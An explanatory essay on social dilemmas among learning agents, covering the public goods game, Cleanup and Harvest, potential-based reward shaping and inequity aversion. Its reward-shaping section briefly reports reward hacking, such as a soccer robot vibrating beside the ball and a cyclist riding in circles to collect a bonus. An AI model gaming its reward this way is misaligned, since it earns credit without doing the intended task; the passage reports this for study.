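# Inequity aversion and reward shaping as remedies for social dilemmas among learning agents, and why they are hard to scale

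## Social dilemmas among learning agents

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. In overfishing, for example, each boat gains from a bigger catch, but the fleet runs out of fish. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) gives deforestation, traffic and Internet congestion as other examples. When several computer programs learn by trial and error in such a situation, each from its own reward alone, they tend to end up acting selfishly.

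Many of the proposed remedies change agents' rewards, which researchers call "reward shaping". Inequity aversion reduces an agent's reward when others earn more or less than it does. Other methods reward each agent for the group's results, or let agents learn to reward one another. It is much less clear whether such remedies work with five hundred agents than with five, partly because "does not scale" has two different meanings in this field.

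### The public goods game

The public goods game is the simplest model that works for any number of agents. Each of N agents holds 1 unit and either keeps it or puts it in a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by k and splits it equally among all N agents, including those who put nothing in. If n agents give, each giver ends up with kn/N and each keeper with 1 + kn/N.

With N = 5 and k = 2, if all five agents give, the pot of 5 becomes 10 and each gets 2. If nobody gives, each agent keeps its 1 unit. If four give and one does not, the pot of 4 becomes 8 and each of the five gets 1.6. The free rider also keeps its original unit, so it ends up with 2.6.

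The per-capita return, a = k/N, is what a contributor gets back from each unit it gives. Here a is 0.4, so an agent loses 0.6 for each unit it gives, whatever the other four do, while the group as a whole gains 1 unit. The game is a social dilemma whenever k lies between 1 and N, because the group gains from every contribution when k is above 1 and the contributor loses when k is below N. Giving nothing is then dominant, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the others do. The game therefore has only one Nash equilibrium (a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone), in which nobody gives.

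The public goods game gives an agent two reasons to defect, while milder dilemmas give it only one. The first is greed, which applies when exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with it. The second is fear, which applies when defecting against a defector yields a higher payoff than cooperating with it. Among the classic two-player games, the Prisoner's Dilemma has both, and mutual defection is its only equilibrium. Stag Hunt has only fear, so mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, though the players may not reach it. Chicken has only greed, and it settles with one player cooperating and the other defecting.

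### From single moves to learned policies

In all these games "cooperate" is a move that a player can pick, but a reinforcement learning agent usually has no single action for cooperating. At each step it makes an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many episodes it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward in the long run. In a Markov game, several such agents share one world, and their joint actions determine each agent's reward and the next state. In the games discussed here, each agent sees only part of that state.

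The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to make each one an independent learner, which learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. But the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists this non-stationarity among the main difficulties of the field.

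Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, brought the two lines of work together. They argued that matrix games leave out most of what makes a real dilemma hard. Real dilemmas unfold over time, and cooperation is a property of a whole policy and comes in degrees. Players also have only partial information, including about what the others have started to do.

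The researchers built two grid-world games to test this. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival from play, though firing earns no reward in itself. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Neither game has an action labelled "defect", so the researchers labelled whole policies instead. They trained agents under scarcity and under plenty, then classed aggressive Gathering policies as defectors and peaceful ones as cooperators. In Wolfpack, lone hunters were the defectors and joint hunters the cooperators. They then played the policies against each other and averaged the scores into a two-by-two payoff table for each game. They counted a game as a social dilemma if its table met the conditions for one.

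Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced all three classic types. Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, a difference the payoff tables did not capture. Leibo and colleagues attribute it to which skill is hard to learn in each game. In Gathering it is aiming at a moving rival, and in Wolfpack it is hunting together. Two games with the same payoff table can therefore lead learners to behave in opposite ways, and a remedy that fixes the payoffs may still fail because the cooperative policy is too hard to learn.

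These experiments had only two players. Anything like a coalition requires at least three, according to *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025). Payoff tables quickly become unwieldy as players are added, and five players with two policies each already need 32 cells. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) moved to groups of five agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, using two games that have since become standard.

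### Cleanup and Harvest

Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which agents must give up some of their own reward to provide something that all share. Apples grow in a field, and an agent earns 1 for each apple it eats. A river some distance away waters the field. On each time step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 until it covers 40 per cent of the river. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and stop growing when it reaches that limit. Every episode starts with the waste just past the limit, so agents have no apples to eat until at least one of them cleans the river.

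Agents remove waste with a cleaning beam. Cleaning brings no direct reward or penalty, but it takes time away from collecting apples. (The paper's appendix gives the chance of an apple as 0.125x for a river of "saturation x". Taken literally, this would mean that dirtier water produces more apples, which contradicts the main text.) A group does well only if some agents clean while others eat, and the rules do not assign these roles. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that human groups took turns, as did artificial agents with a model of reputation.

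Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which agents are tempted to overuse a resource that all share. Apples are again worth 1 each, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. An eaten apple grows back at a rate that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it, counted along the grid:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 3 or more | 0.05 |

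In Harvest, a picked apple takes 20 steps on average to regrow if three apples remain nearby and 200 if only one does. A patch that agents have stripped bare never recovers. Agents therefore cooperate by leaving some apples unpicked, whereas in Cleanup they cooperate by going elsewhere to clear waste.

Both games also give every agent a fining beam. A hit reduces the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and a miss has no penalty. Later versions change these rules. In the Cleanup of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), cleaning reduces the agent's reward by 1, and a fine can also remove its target for 25 steps. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the game has the same name.

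### Reading a Schelling diagram

To check that a game with many players really is a dilemma, researchers draw a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It takes the view of one agent that is deciding what to do. The horizontal axis gives the number of other agents who cooperate. One line shows what the agent earns if it joins them, and the other shows what it earns if it defects. For the public goods game above, the two lines pass through these points:

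| Others who give | Payoff for giving | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

An agent gains by defecting wherever the defection line is above the cooperation line, and here it is above it everywhere, by a constant 0.6. Yet an agent receives more when everyone gives (2.0, the right-hand end of the cooperation line) than when nobody does (1.0, the left-hand end of the defection line), which makes the game a dilemma. A defection line that is above the cooperation line towards the left indicates fear, and one that is above it towards the right indicates greed. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reverses these two labels for games with many agents, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses.

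Nobody can calculate such lines for Cleanup or Harvest, so researchers estimate them by training agents. To force the behaviour they needed, Hughes and colleagues blocked some Harvest agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and in Cleanup they took the cleaning beam away from the free riders and gave the other agents a small group reward. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of these and other games, took its cooperators from runs with a shared reward and its defectors from runs with individual rewards.

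The diagrams show that Cleanup and Harvest pose different dilemmas. The problem in Cleanup is greed. At least three agents must clean before apples grow, and once enough of them do, an agent earns more by staying in the field. The problem in the open version of Harvest is fear. If everyone else holds back, an agent does best by holding back too, but a single defector does severe harm because it eats the last apple in a patch. A remedy must therefore keep agents cleaning in Cleanup even when they could safely shirk, and stop nearly every agent from defecting in Harvest.

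### Measuring the outcome

No single score captures how well a group is doing, and Hughes and colleagues use several. One of these, collective return, measures how much reward the agents earn together. The paper's text describes it as an average over players, but its formula adds up all the players' rewards and divides by the length of the episode. If every group is the same size, this difference changes only the units. It matters a good deal when comparing five agents with fifty, because the total can rise while each agent earns less.

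Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. If agent i earns Rᵢ over an episode, then

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

E is 1 when all agents earn the same amount and 0.2 when one agent out of five takes everything. It is still 0.91 in the public goods game with a lone free rider, so a high value does not rule out exploitation. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that eats steadily through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, and a group that strips the orchard at the start scores far lower. Cleanup has an additional measure, the amount of waste that agents clear.

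### Why selfish learners fail

Selfish learners do badly on these measures. Guo and colleagues trained independent learners on their own rewards and got a return of 0 in Cleanup, against 970 when they used the same algorithm with a team reward, which is based on the group's total and is the same for every agent. In open Harvest the returns were 67 and 420. The algorithm can therefore find at least some good policies, but it did not find them when agents were trained on their individual rewards.

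Hughes and colleagues attribute this to two obstacles. The first, which they call collective action, is that agents have to reach a good joint arrangement while all of them are still learning, and the bad arrangements are stable. An agent that starts cleaning alone loses apples and gets little in return, and if the others clean, it can stop cleaning and eat apples instead.

The other obstacle is credit assignment over time, which means working out which earlier action caused a reward that arrives much later. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1 immediately. The loss is a long run of apples that never appear, and it is hard to separate from the effects of what the other agents did in the meantime. Discounting makes this worse, because with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the default that Leibo's group used in 2017, an apple 200 steps away counts for about 13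 per cent of an apple now. Hughes's group calls dilemmas of this type intertemporal, because defection is the best choice over a short enough horizon. In Gathering, by contrast, more patient agents defected more, since the benefit of knocking out a rival comes only later.

Recent experiments with language models help separate the two obstacles, because these models can write down the long-term consequences they expect. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested eight current models in teams of five on versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. Each team played the same map five times, and the agents carried notes from one trial to the next. Every team exhausted the orchard in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the eight, correctly inferred that it should wait for apples to regrow, and its orchard lasted much longer than the others. From the third trial on, though, almost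 all of its agents gave up on restraint. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". These agents had understood the delayed harm of overharvesting but still faced the collective action problem. The evidence is only suggestive about reinforcement learners, because the study used three random seeds per model and its agents adapted through notes instead of training.

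The same researchers also put five different models in one team. A single cooperative agent kept the river clean, giving up reward to do so, but in the orchard one restrained agent could not stop the other four from overharvesting. These results are consistent with the greed and fear in the Schelling diagrams.

### Two meanings of "does not scale"

All of this happens with about five agents. One reason a remedy can fail in larger groups is that the incentive to defect grows. In the public goods game with k fixed at 2, going from 5 agents to 50 cuts the per-capita return from 0.4 to 0.04. Full cooperation is still worth 2 to each agent, but an agent that gives now loses 0.96 instead of 0.6. A remedy has to offset that loss, and more computing power doesn't reduce it. The result depends on the game, since the return stays the same if k grows in proportion to the number of agents. Fatima and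 colleagues point to an older result that cooperation which holds between two players may break down in a large group, and they add that one player's effect on the others becomes harder to discern.

Adding agents also makes learning, observing and computing more demanding. With 8 actions each, five agents have 32,768 joint actions and fifty agents have more than 10⁴⁵, so an algorithm that models joint actions directly soon becomes impractical. Independent learners avoid this growth but face more non-stationarity. Du and colleagues also mention a contrary argument, that under some conditions a growing population pushes agents to explore and gets them past plateaus where a small group would stay stuck.

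A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2018 that inequity aversion "scales more easily" to large populations because it does not require agents to model one another's behaviour. That claim is about how demanding the learning is, and their experiments on Cleanup and Harvest used no more than five agents.

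## Reward shaping that preserves a game and reward shaping that changes it

Credit assignment, one of the two obstacles that defeat selfish learners, also affects an agent that learns alone, and researchers invented reward shaping to deal with it in that setting. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) gives the example of a soccer player that gets a reward only after a goal. A goal follows a long string of moves, and the reward doesn't show which of them helped. Early in training the player may never score, and then it has nothing to learn from. The obvious remedy is to add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for touching the ball.

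Such bonuses can teach agents unintended behaviour. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes several cases. A soccer robot with a bonus for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A simulated cyclist with a bonus for moving towards its goal rode in small circles, earning the bonus on every lap without arriving. Another agent, with a bonus for visiting places it could not predict, ended up watching a screen of flashing random images. In all three cases the learning algorithm worked properly, but the bonus had changed which behaviour was best.

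### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this type to the form of the bonus, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. An agent that moves from s to s′ then receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If the potential rises towards the goal, the cyclist earns something for approaching and loses it again for turning back. With γ = 1, a full circle earns exactly nothing.

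The same cancellation happens on any route. A reward at step t counts for γᵗ, so the first three steps contribute:

| Step | Extra reward after discounting |
|---|---|
| 0 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 1 | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 2 | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

The positive term in each row reappears with a minus sign in the next, so the three rows add up to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials stay bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by this amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

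When an episode does end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the agent can influence it through the state it finishes in. Suppose a designer sets the potential in Harvest to the number of apples left in the orchard, with γ = 0.99. If episodes lasted 50 steps, γᵀ would be about 0.6, and an agent would gain about 12 by finishing with 20 apples left, which can change the best policy. Over Harvest's actual 1,000 steps, discounting makes this term negligible. The usual fix, which Forbes and colleagues credit to Grzes (2017), is to set the potential of the final state to zero. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes that the shift depends only on the endpoints of a trajectory and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but this is safe to conclude only if the final state's potential is zero.

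The guarantee also requires the shaping term to use the learner's discount factor. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) used a discount factor of 1.0 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of their experiments on a simulated factory. The guarantee therefore did not apply, though they judged the practical effect negligible in their case.

Shaping that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged helps by changing where learning starts. An agent that uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. Shaping with Φ has the same effect on the agent's behaviour as adding Φ(s) to all its starting estimates for state s. The designer is giving the agent a first guess about which states are good, and the agent corrects the guess with experience.

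### The theorem for several agents

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended both results to Markov games. If all policies are fixed except one agent's, shaping changes that agent's return by −Φ(s₀) whichever policy it picks, so its best reply to the others stays the same. This holds for every agent, so the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original.

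The guarantee holds even if each agent has its own potential, and whether the designer shapes the rewards of some agents or all of them. It also holds for any number of agents, because the proof doesn't depend on how many there are. But it covers only incentives, and a large group may still fail to learn any equilibrium.

Lu and colleagues also proved a converse: for any bonus that does not have the potential-based form, there is a game whose equilibria it changes. Their construction gives one player a choice between a direct route to the end and a detour. A potential-based bonus adds the same amount on both routes. Suppose some other bonus adds 4 more on the detour. If the direct route earns 2 in extrinsic reward and the detour earns 0, the player prefers the direct route by 2 without the bonus and the detour by 2 with it. The converse only guarantees that such a game exists, so a bonus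 without the potential-based form may still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged.

### A dilemma that shaping cannot remove

The theorem is good news for anyone who wants to speed up learning without side effects. For a social dilemma it is bad news, because the equilibrium is the problem. Take the public goods game with two agents and k = 1.5. The per-capita return is 0.75, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. One agent's payoffs are:

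| | Other gives | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Keep | 1.75 | 1.0 |

Suppose a designer tries to encourage giving with potential-based shaping. The game ends after one move, in a state whose potential is zero, so shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the agent's reward whatever either agent does. With Φ(s₀) = −2, every number in the table goes up by 2, and keeping is still better than giving by 0.25 in both columns.

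The potential adds no lasting reward even when the game is repeated. Suppose the state records the previous round, and "both gave" has a potential of 10 while every other state has 0. With γ = 0.99, each agent receives 9.9 on entering "both gave", loses 0.1 for every round it stays there, and loses 10 when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly.

In Cleanup, a designer could use a potential that rises as the river gets cleaner. An agent that removed some waste would then get a reward straight away instead of waiting for the apples, which could help with credit assignment. But an agent that stayed in the field would receive the same reward for the same change in the river, so any agent that could safely shirk before the shaping still could.

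### Which equilibrium the agents learn

When a game already has a good equilibrium alongside a bad one, as in Stag Hunt, however, shaping can affect which one the agents reach, though it leaves both in place. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a game with a similar structure. One agent's opening move takes the pair either to a safe state, worth 9, or to a risky one, where each agent picks one of two actions. They earn 10 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action.

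Two independent Q-learners played each version in 100 runs. Without shaping, they converged to the best outcome in 72 per cent of runs. With higher potentials on the risky state and on a successful match, they did so in every run. Putting the highest potential on the mismatch instead, as a deliberately bad hint, led the agents to play safe, which is an equilibrium of the original game. They never settled on the best outcome or learned to mismatch. They mismatched consistently only with an ordinary bonus of 30 for reaching the mismatch.

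Shaping has this influence because it changes what the agents try early on. When one agent explores differently, the other has different experiences and learns different replies. Even agents given the bad hint converged faster than unshaped ones, after about 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000. Fast convergence therefore doesn't show that the potential was a good one.

Potential-based shaping may therefore still help in some social dilemmas. In open Harvest, where an agent benefits from restraint as long as everyone else shows it, a good potential might steer a group toward restraint. A long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can also have cooperative equilibria, because players can punish a defector in later rounds. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 2008 experiment on that game by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, in which a shaped agent led an unshaped one to a joint policy with a higher average reward.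 Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that relying on repetition has limits, because an agent may not be able to tell that another is shirking, and the bad equilibria still exist. Where no cooperative equilibrium exists, a remedy has to change the game the agents face.

### Changing the game

The simplest such change is to replace each agent's reward with the sum of both agents' rewards. In the two-agent public goods game, each agent receives 3 if both give, 2.5 if one gives and 2 if neither does. Giving is now the best choice whatever the other agent does, so mutual giving is the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán makes the same change to a Prisoner's Dilemma to show how shaping can produce "a different game with a different answer". He thinks this may well be the right engineering decision, provided the designer reports it as a change to the problem and not as a faster way to solve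 it.

In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when each player receives the sum of both rewards. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets −1. If one player switches from mutual defection to cooperation, the total falls from 4 to 3, so neither player gains by switching alone.

A smaller change is to add a bonus only when both agents give. In the public goods game above, any bonus over 0.25 makes mutual giving an equilibrium, because free riding on a giver no longer earns more. Mutual keeping is also an equilibrium, since an agent that gives alone still gets 0.75 instead of 1. The bonus turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, so the agents may still fail to reach mutual giving. Willis and colleagues report that rewards tied to the group's average have helped learners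 reach the better equilibrium in Stag Hunt itself.

Changing the game can also cause the unintended behaviour that the theorem was meant to rule out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary bonuses for individual agents may encourage free riding or stabilise undesirable conventions. Forbes and colleagues offer a way to remove such risks by converting almost any intrinsic reward into potential-based form, so that it can no longer alter a single agent's best policy. But converting a reward for cooperating in this way would remove the added incentive that made it a remedy for the dilemma.

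Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated football teams with a potential from a vision-language model. The model scored how well an image of the match fitted a written instruction, such as one asking for cooperative attacking play. They set the final potential to zero to keep the equilibria fixed, and the teams won more often. *ARMS* (2026), which generates the shaping automatically, also builds on a formal condition for preserving the Nash equilibria. Both methods are designed for sparse rewards. Players on a football team share one reward, so there is no social dilemma among them for the shaping to remove.

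*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) instead uses a bonus that is meant to change the payoffs. Agents received it for accepting a higher energy cost than they had to, if doing so lowered prices for others. In a simulation with four appliances, agents with the bonus reached the socially optimal equilibrium more often. Because the bonus changes the payoffs, the fair test of it is the agents' extrinsic costs, excluding the bonus.

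### Would a self-interested agent accept the change?

Willis and colleagues object that reward shaping often does not specify where the extra reward comes from. An intrinsic reward "may not be rational to adopt" for a self-interested agent, which cares only about what it earns in the game.

The public goods game shows how strong this objection is. Suppose two companies each own one of the agents, and only the first trains its agent on the pair's total payoff. That agent gives and the other keeps, so the first company earns 0.75 and the second earns 1.75. The first would have earned 1 by training a selfish agent. If both companies train their agents on the total, each earns 1.5. Their choice of reward therefore has the same payoffs as the original dilemma, and a selfish reward is dominant.

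Some intrinsic rewards expose an agent to less harm. An agent that gets a bonus only when both agents give still does best by keeping when the other keeps, so nobody can exploit it. But the bonus alone doesn't produce cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test with language models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation was made the most valuable outcome for one agent and the other's payoffs stayed the same. Under ordinary training, the pairs still ended in mutual defection. They did better when the first agent was trained to influence how its partner learned, which is what "shaping" means in the paper's title. The paper also mentions a set-up in which the equilibrium shifted to one agent cooperating while the other defected.

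The objection is much weaker when one designer controls every agent. A company that trains its whole fleet of warehouse robots can give them any reward it likes and judge the result by the fleet's output, and no robot has a separate owner who would profit from making it selfish. In the standard experiments on Cleanup and Harvest, the same researchers also train the whole group, so the results don't show that independent owners would choose such rewards. Those owners would need an agreement they can enforce, or somebody else with the power to change their payoffs.

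### Who sets the added reward

Remedies that change the game therefore differ in who has to act, and in who pays:

| Who sets the added reward | Examples | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's designer | Inequity aversion, rewards based on the group's results | A term in the training objective, which costs nothing in the game |
| The other agents | Gifts, agreed shares of future reward, learned incentives | The giver's own reward |
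| An outside planner | Subsidies, taxes, fines | The planner's budget, or the agents themselves |

Designers have the most freedom, because an intrinsic reward is only a number used in training. They can write it by hand or search for it automatically, and Willis and colleagues mention a genetic algorithm that tuned a neural network to produce one. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) criticises current methods of this kind, including inequity aversion, because they cannot model populations whose members have different preferences. Some designer-set rewards can, however. According to Willis and colleagues' summary, McKee and colleagues trained both uniform and mixed populations and found some evidence that mixed ones achieve more equal payoffs.

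Some designers leave the rewards as they are and change the learning rule. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) compute one policy update that would raise the agent's own return and another that would raise the group's, then balance the two when they conflict. An independent owner has the same reason to refuse this method as to refuse an intrinsic reward, because the agent no longer pursues only its own return.

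When one agent rewards another, it gives up what the other gains, so the group's total reward stays the same unless behaviour changes. A selfish agent may still find a transfer worthwhile if the recipient then acts in ways that earn the giver more. If agents decide on transfers action by action, each strategy must specify a transfer for every combination of actions in every state, which Willis and colleagues consider too burdensome. They instead propose a single agreement before play begins.

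An outside planner needs money or authority, but it does not need the agents to be generous. Game theorists call the cost of making an outcome dominant through outside payments its K-implementation. In the two-agent public goods game, the planner must promise each agent slightly more than 0.25 for giving. If both give, the planner pays slightly more than 0.5 in total, and the agents' joint earnings from the game rise from 2 to 3.

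## Inequity aversion as an added reward

Inequity aversion is an intrinsic reward that an agent's designer sets. The idea comes from economics. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed that some people dislike earning less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike earning more. They wanted to explain why people share generously in some laboratory games and act ruthlessly in others. Hughes, Leibo and their colleagues later built both dislikes into learning agents.

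### Envy and guilt in one formula

If N players earn x₁, …, x_N, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other N − 1 players. The α term penalises player i for being behind, and the β term penalises it for being ahead. Researchers often call them envy and guilt. In a software agent these are only names for two penalties, and an "envious" agent is one whose reward includes the α term.

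Suppose three players earn 1, 2 and 6:

| Payoff | Average shortfall | Average lead | Utility | With α = 1, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 5)/2 = 3 | 0 | 1 − 3α | −2 |
| 2 | (0 + 4)/2 = 2 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | 2 − 2α − 0.5β | −0.3 |
| 6 | 0 | (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 | 6 − 4.5β | 3.3 |

The middle player incurs both penalties. The top player loses almost half of its payoff to guilt but still would not give any money away. Giving 1 unit to one of the others would reduce its average lead by 1.5, which is worth 0.9 at β = 0.6, less than the unit it would give up.

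Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than α. They keep β below 1 because, in a two-player game, a player with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their own lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. They put no upper limit on α. With α = 4, a player who is behind will pay one dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

Players compare themselves with each of the others but ignore inequality among those others. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the total weight of the comparisons the same for any group size, so each comparison counts for less as the group grows.

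### The behaviour it was built to explain

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71 per cent of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and fewer than 4 per cent gave less than 20 per cent. Responders often rejected low offers.

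Fair divisions disappeared when players had to compete. In one experiment, run in four countries, nine proposers each offered a share of a sum of money to a single responder, who could accept only the highest offer. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting the whole sum.

The same preferences can produce both results. A responder with α = 1 rejects any offer below a third, because the envy outweighs the money. In the market game, no proposer can prevent an unequal outcome by offering less, since another proposer will make the winning offer. Even a very envious proposer therefore does best by outbidding the others.

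Public goods experiments presented a similar puzzle. Across a dozen sets of results, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round. But when Fehr and Gächter (1996) let players pay to reduce one another's earnings, roughly 80 per cent gave everything.

The five-player public goods game with a per-capita return of a = 0.4 shows how the model accounts for this. If the other four give, a player that keeps its unit earns 2.6 and is 1 ahead of each of them, so its utility is 2.6 − β. Giving earns 2 and creates no inequality, so it is better when β is above 0.6, or 1 − a in general. If all five players have such a β, guilt turns the dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, where universal giving and universal keeping are both equilibria. Universal keeping remains an equilibrium because a lone giver would earn less and also fall behind everyone else.

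One selfish player is enough to undo cooperation. If it keeps its unit while the other four give, each giver earns 1.6 and is 1 behind the free rider, for a utility of 1.6 − 0.25α. A giver that switches to keeping earns 2.2 and is 1 ahead of the three remaining givers, for a utility of 2.2 − 0.75β. With β below 1 and α at least as large as β, switching is always better. Envy makes giving even less attractive, since it lowers a giver's utility when another player keeps its unit.

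When players can punish, envy helps instead. An envious player will pay to bring a free rider down, so its threat to do so is credible. Fehr and Schmidt show that a single player of this type can keep an otherwise selfish group contributing. It needs enough guilt to give when everyone else gives, and taking 1 unit from a free rider must cost it less than

α / ((N − 1)(1 + α)).

With five players and α = 4, that limit is 0.2. The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest takes 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's, so the sender loses only 0.02 for each unit the target loses. At that ratio, an α of 0.1 would satisfy the condition.

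The theory therefore predicts that guilt works only if nearly everyone has it, while envy combined with punishment can work through one player. Fehr and Schmidt admit that their own test of the model was crude. They chose a plausible spread of α and β to match the ultimatum game, then checked whether it also fitted the other games. By their figures, fewer than 3 per cent of groups in a typical four-player public goods game with a return of 0.5 could sustain giving without punishment, consistent with the heavy free riding experimenters had seen.

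### From one payoff to a stream of rewards

The inequity aversion formula needs a single payoff for each player, but a Markov game doesn't provide one until the episode ends. Rewards arrive one at a time, on different steps for different agents, so applying the formula at every step gives misleading results.

Suppose two agents take turns eating from a patch, with one apple eaten every second step, so neither stays ahead for long. Whenever an apple is eaten, the eater gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, so the eater is penalized by β and the other by α. Now suppose that one agent eats every fourth step and the other never eats. Each apple still brings a penalty of β for the eater and α for the other agent. Comparing rewards step by step therefore can't distinguish taking turns from being left out. Comparing totals at the end of the episode would, but an agent learns very little about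 an apple it ate on step 10 from a penalty on step 1,000.

Hughes and colleagues solved this by giving each agent a smoothed reward, a running total of its recent rewards that fades with time:

eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t).

Here rᵢ(t) is the extrinsic reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number that the designer chooses to control how fast old rewards fade. The penalties compare these smoothed rewards, and the agent learns from the result:

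uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

Every agent can see the smoothed rewards of all the others at every step. That is a lot of information in a game where agents otherwise see only their own surroundings.

(The published formula has an index slip in the guilt term, where it subtracts one eⱼ from another. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, print the term as it appears above. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, an earlier version of the same work, multiplied each smoothed value by the agent's current reward. Taken literally, that would remove both penalties on any step when nobody earned anything.)

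Smoothing makes the two situations at the patch look very different. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the experiments. They use γλ = 0.965 (roughly the product of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975), α = 5 and β = 0.05. Each entry is the total penalty per apple.

| | Taking turns | One agent never eats |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt of the eater, step by step | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guilt of the eater, smoothed | 0.05 | 1.4 |
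| Envy of the other agent, step by step | 5 | 5 |
| Envy of the other agent, smoothed | 5 | 143 |

Smoothing doesn't remove the penalties from fair turn-taking. It makes lasting inequality about 28 times as costly.

### How much a small weight can weigh

A β of 0.05 would be negligible in a one-shot public goods game, but it matters in a Markov game because each apple adds to the smoothed reward for many steps. The apple adds 1 when the agent eats it, γλ on the next step, (γλ)² on the step after that, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − γλ), which is about 28.6 when γλ is 0.965.

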